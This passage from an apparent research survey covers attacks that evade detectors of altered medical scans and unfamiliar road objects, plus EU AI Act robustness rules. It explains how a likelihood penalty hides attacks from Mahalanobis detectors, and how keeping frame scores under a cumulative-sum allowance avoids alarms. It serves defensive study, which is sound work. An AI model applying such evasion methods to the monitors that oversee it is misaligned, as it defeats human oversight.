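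(1 − p₁)(w_i0 − w_i1).

Here p₁ is the probability of class 1, and w_i0 and w_i1 are the fixed weights from the feature to the two classes. Since 1 − p₁ is always positive, the sign never changes, so every step of the attack pushes a feature the same way. After enough steps, the feature reaches values that no real scan produces.

Their own attack adds a penalty for looking unusual. For each layer, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the features of training images from the target class. The attack then minimises

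L_class + Σ_ℓ (λ_ℓ/2) (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ),

where L_class is the classification loss, f_ℓ(x) the features at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ and Σ_ℓ the mean and covariance of the Gaussian that fits them best. The attacker knows the classifier's parameters and has training data, but does not know which detector is in use. No pixel value may change by more than 1/256.

These AUROC percentages measure how well each detector tells altered from unaltered scans under PGD, first without the penalty and then with it. The last detector is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that Yao and colleagues trained to separate normal from adversarial features.

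| Detector | Retina, plain | Retina, hidden | X-ray, plain | X-ray, hidden | CT, plain | CT, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Kernel density | 99.4 | 73.4 | 100 | 82.3 | 100 | 61.5 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6 | 73.2 | 100 | 49.1 | 100 | 49.3 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 | 23.1 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 | 75.5 |

The hidden attack still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of the retina images, 90.9% of the X-rays and every CT scan. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged none of the altered ones. Kernel density flagged 13.2% of the altered retina images and 50.5% of the altered X-rays.

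The Mahalanobis detector did worst partly because the penalty closely resembles its score. A detector could also flag suspiciously typical scans, as with likelihood scores, but the attacker could then aim for an average distance.

Yao and colleagues also found that a given change to the pixels moves the features of medical images further than those of ordinary photographs. This makes careless attacks easier to notice but gives a careful attacker more control. Small pixel changes are a realistic threat in medicine because someone with access to a hospital's files could alter a scan after it is recorded.

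All the scans were of types the classifiers were trained on, so the experiment does not measure how well a detector rejects altered scans of other types. The same penalty could move the features of such scans towards those of a known diagnosis, much as the attack on CLIP features did with unrelated photographs.

### Unknown objects in road scenes

Driving systems often use segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so a monitor has to find an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street scene. Scores developed for image classification do this poorly. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of road scenes, reports weak results for plain confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. An unfamiliar road surface alone degraded the Mahalanobis score.

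In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) train a second network, ObsNet, to predict which pixels a segmentation network has labelled wrongly. ObsNet takes the image and the segmentation network's intermediate features as input. A good segmentation network makes too few mistakes for ObsNet to learn from, so the researchers create more. They choose a randomly shaped region of a training image and change its pixels by one gradient step that makes the segmentation fail there. ObsNet then learns to flag the region.

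Training on these local attacks raised AUROC from 89.1% to 90.9% on street scenes with pasted-in animals (CamVid), from 89.7% to 92.7% on simulated streets with objects such as helicopters, and from 81.7% to 82.8% on real streets where motorcycles and trains were the unfamiliar objects. Attacking whole images during training helped less than attacking random shapes, which look more like objects.

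Besnier and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 44.6% with the animals and 60.3% on the real streets at the threshold that catches 95% of errors. These rates are per pixel, and a car could ignore small isolated patches, but the warnings would still need a lot of filtering before they could trigger the brakes.

ObsNet is trained using attacks, but the results above are for unfamiliar objects that nobody had altered, and they do not show that it would withstand an attack on itself. ObsNet starts from the segmentation network's weights and uses its features, so a change that makes an obstacle's features resemble those of empty road might fool both networks. With an independent monitor, the attacker would have to solve two less related problems, but Besnier and colleagues found that ObsNet's AUROC fell from 89.1% to 74.4% without the shared features.

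*Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) considers attacks that erase pedestrians from the segmentation, and uses the uncertainty of the class probabilities to detect them. Those attacks target the segmentation, not the uncertainty. A limited search found no attack designed to defeat a road-scene anomaly detector.

### Attacks spread over many frames

A camera takes many images of the same object, which generally helps the defender. A monitor that catches 22% of altered frames, as in the earlier example, would have a more than 99.9% chance of raising at least one alarm for an object in view for 30 frames, if the frames were independent. But successive frames are very similar, so an attack that works on one will often work on the next. A monitor that reacts to single frames also makes false alarms easier to cause, because the attacker has to succeed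 on only one frame.

Some monitors therefore add up evidence over time. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) uses a cumulative sum with an allowance of 12 and an alarm level of 80. In this kind of sum, each frame adds its strangeness score minus the allowance, and the total never falls below zero. To take invented scores, frames that each score 28 add 16 apiece, so the total rises from zero and passes 80 on the sixth frame. An attacker who keeps every score below 12 never triggers the alarm. An attacker can also avoid it by following each frame that scores 28 with two that score 4, because the total keeps returning to zero.

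*AD²* (2026) studied attacks that disturb a car's camera with sound or electromagnetic signals, using the driving simulator CARLA. Disturbing only some of the frames made current systems drive significantly worse. The proposed detector, a small transformer, worked well against attackers who did not know about it. *AD²* argues that evading the detector would require very precise signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. That argument is reasonable for injected signals, but it does not apply to an attacker who can paint or print a pattern.

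*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tests a monitor on a self-driving car attacked with painted road lines in the CARLA simulator. The lines steered the car off course and caused a crash in 69 of 105 runs. The monitor, based on a variational autoencoder, compared each frame with normal driving, and it clearly marked the painted road as unfamiliar in the run that the paper illustrates. However, the lines were optimised to fool only the driving network. The paper calls for research on attacks that fool both the controller and the monitor, but a limited search found no simulator study that had tried one.

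*GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a safety filter to a controller whose perception network may receive inputs altered by up to a fixed amount. It aims to keep the system safe under any such change, without having to detect the attack. Like the certificates of GOOD and ProoD, it requires a limit on how much the attacker can change the input.

### From pixels to the street

Most attacks on detectors change a stored image, but an attacker on the street can usually change only the scene. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise optimised for one image stops working when the angle or the light changes. Physical attacks therefore tend to use printed patches, which are visible but cover only a small area. The guarantees of GOOD and ProoD do not apply to these patches because they change individual pixels too much.

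*PhysGAN* (Kong, 2020) showed that a single roadside sign, optimised over sequences of video frames, can keep misleading a steering network as the car approaches. An attack on a monitored car would also have to keep the monitor's score in the normal range from every distance and angle, which should be harder than misleading the steering network alone.

In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, small changes to the road surface led a production Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane, and adversarial images set off its automatic wipers. Both attacks targeted driving functions, not a runtime monitor.

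Researchers have also tested monitors that check a car's internal network for forged messages, rather than checking for unfamiliar images. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) found that attacks were much weaker when the attacker had to prepare them on a model other than the target, though one method still lowered detection rates by about 20% for most types of intrusion. Using a model with the same architecture as the target gave the attacker no noticeable advantage if the training data differed.

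None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a monitor in service. The results for monitors come from stored images, simulators and a laboratory track. Real attacks could also be hard to recognise, because an attack that evades the monitor leaves no alarm in the vehicle's records.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to a list of threats that includes adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a runtime monitor, a perturbation size or a minimum detection rate.

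These obligations do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the later date covers products in section A of the Act's Annex I, which include medical devices.

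Cars and aircraft are in section B of that annex in the 2024 text. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors.

For medical devices, the Act presumes that a system meets the requirements if it conforms to the EU's harmonised standards. The European Parliament timeline lists only one such standard as published by October 2026, a standard for quality management. The others are still in development, so manufacturers have no harmonised standard specifying how strong an attack a monitor must withstand.
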